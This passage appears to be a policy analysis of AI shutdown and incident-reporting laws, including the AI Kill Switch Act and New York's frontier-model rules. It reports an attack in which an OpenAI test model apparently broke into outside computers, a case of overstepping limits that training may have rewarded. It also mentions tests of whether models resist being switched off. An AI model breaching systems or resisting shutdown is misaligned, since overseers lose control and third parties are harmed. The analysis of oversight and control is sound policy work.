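The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models. Companies would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. If the Secretary decided that such an incident had occurred, the department could order a company to restrict a model or shut it down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July.

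A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail by default, although the company could still go to court.

The sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack, but their bill probably would not cover a repeat of it. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the attack public, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The bill's definition of a "covered incident" excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming" (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) "or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event apparently would not trigger the emergency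 power.

The government could argue that a test stops being a test once the model breaks into somebody else's computers. The bill supports this argument a little by defining red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing". The bill also covers only technology that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It would therefore not cover a prototype used only inside the company, even without the testing exclusion.

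Some exclusion for testing is sensible, because developers test whether a model will resist being switched off, and they would have a reason to stop running these tests if every bad result counted as an incident. Congress could keep the exclusion and still cover attacks like the one in July by ending it when a model reaches a system that the testers had no permission to use. Congress would also have to cover models that a company has not offered to anyone.

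OpenAI's staff considered stopping the test on 27 June and chose not to. A legal duty to have a switch would not have changed that decision unless the law or the company's own rules also specified when to use it.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January.

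### When should the duty to file begin?

An earlier trigger would cover more of these dangers, but the developer would have less to put in the file.

| Trigger | What the developer could report | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Planned computing power, security, and rules for stopping a test | Nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do |
| Internal use | Early test results, and what the model can reach | Testing may not count as use |
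| First outside access | More test results | Some models never leave the company |
| General release | Full test results and final safeguards | Harm may already have occurred during testing |

A filing at the start of training would have covered OpenAI's prototype, but it could not have described behaviour that developed later. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the attack emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack. Axios reports that OpenAI found its training may have accidentally rewarded some of that behaviour. McKernon and colleagues' objection that a model's abilities are unknown when training starts therefore still holds.

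An early filing should therefore be short and describe the developer's precautions. The developer could list which systems the model can reach, who watches the tests and what would make it stop a test. It can answer these questions without knowing how good the model will be at biology, and can update the answers as it learns more.

Requiring developers to file before they first give outsiders access to a model is a poor way to address dangers that arise during testing. If New York dropped its exception for outside evaluators, the law would cover some tests with outside partners, but developers would have to file before getting independent help. Some would probably do more testing in-house.

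Internal use is the most promising trigger to add to release, provided that the law counts testing as use. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports on unreleased models. They cite METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which argues that a regular schedule gives companies less reason to rush their assessments before a launch. A schedule would still need a separate rule for urgent events, since the Hugging Face attack began and ended between two quarterly deadlines.

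### Models that the registry misses

Because New York's heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, a new company could use investors' money to build a very powerful model and use it internally for a year without having to file any documents with the state, unless something went badly wrong. A developer whose models all stay below 10^26 operations has no duties under the Act.

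New York's law covers models used in the state wherever the company is based, so the main problem with foreign developers is enforcement. A company with no staff, property or sales in the United States can ignore a fine much more easily than one with American customers to lose.

Thieves will not register the models they steal, so the state has to rely on the original developer to report the theft. Under all three state laws, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If Northfield discovers that somebody has copied Heron but nobody has been hurt, it does not have to report the theft as an incident. The duty might begin months later, when a person falls ill from a virus that the thief made with Heron's help. Arnold and Llerena would make theft reportable even without harm, which seems an easy improvement because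 the developer already knows the fact that officials most need.

Openly published weights are the strongest reason to keep a gate at release. If officials find a problem, a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but not weights that people have already downloaded, so a report published on release day comes too late. Even China probably doesn't require a filing just to publish weights.

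The AI Kill Switch Act would do little about open-weight models. It applies to companies that offer their technology through a hosted service or something similar, so it might not cover a company that only posts model files for download. In an interview published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu justified the bill by pointing to hacks by closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights. Wiener told Mission Local that many open models come from overseas and are already freely available. Filing requirements imposed later could not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

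### Working out who was responsible

A filing that fails to prevent an accident can still help investigators afterwards. Axios reported that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states asked the company to preserve documents. Investigators can demand internal records, but they have to establish what the company should have done in response to the warnings it received.

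The outside review of the attack left much of that question open. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study its agents' behaviour. Fortune reports that they examined the period from 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says 26 June to 13 July, but neither period includes the warning signs in May. Mission Local also reports that the researchers agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded.

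Suppose that before training Heron, Northfield had filed a rule that it would stop any test within an hour of the model contacting an outside computer, and had named the manager responsible. If the test ran for two more weeks after an alert, investigators could compare the alert with the filing and ask the manager why the test continued. In New York, the Attorney General could also seek a penalty if the rule were part of Northfield's safety framework. Knowing this in advance, the manager might stop the test.

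Such a rule works only if somebody notices the contact. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but the company did not begin the search that found them until 23 July. It acknowledges that watching the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A useful filing would therefore have to state who reads the logs, how soon they read them, and what happens when they find something.
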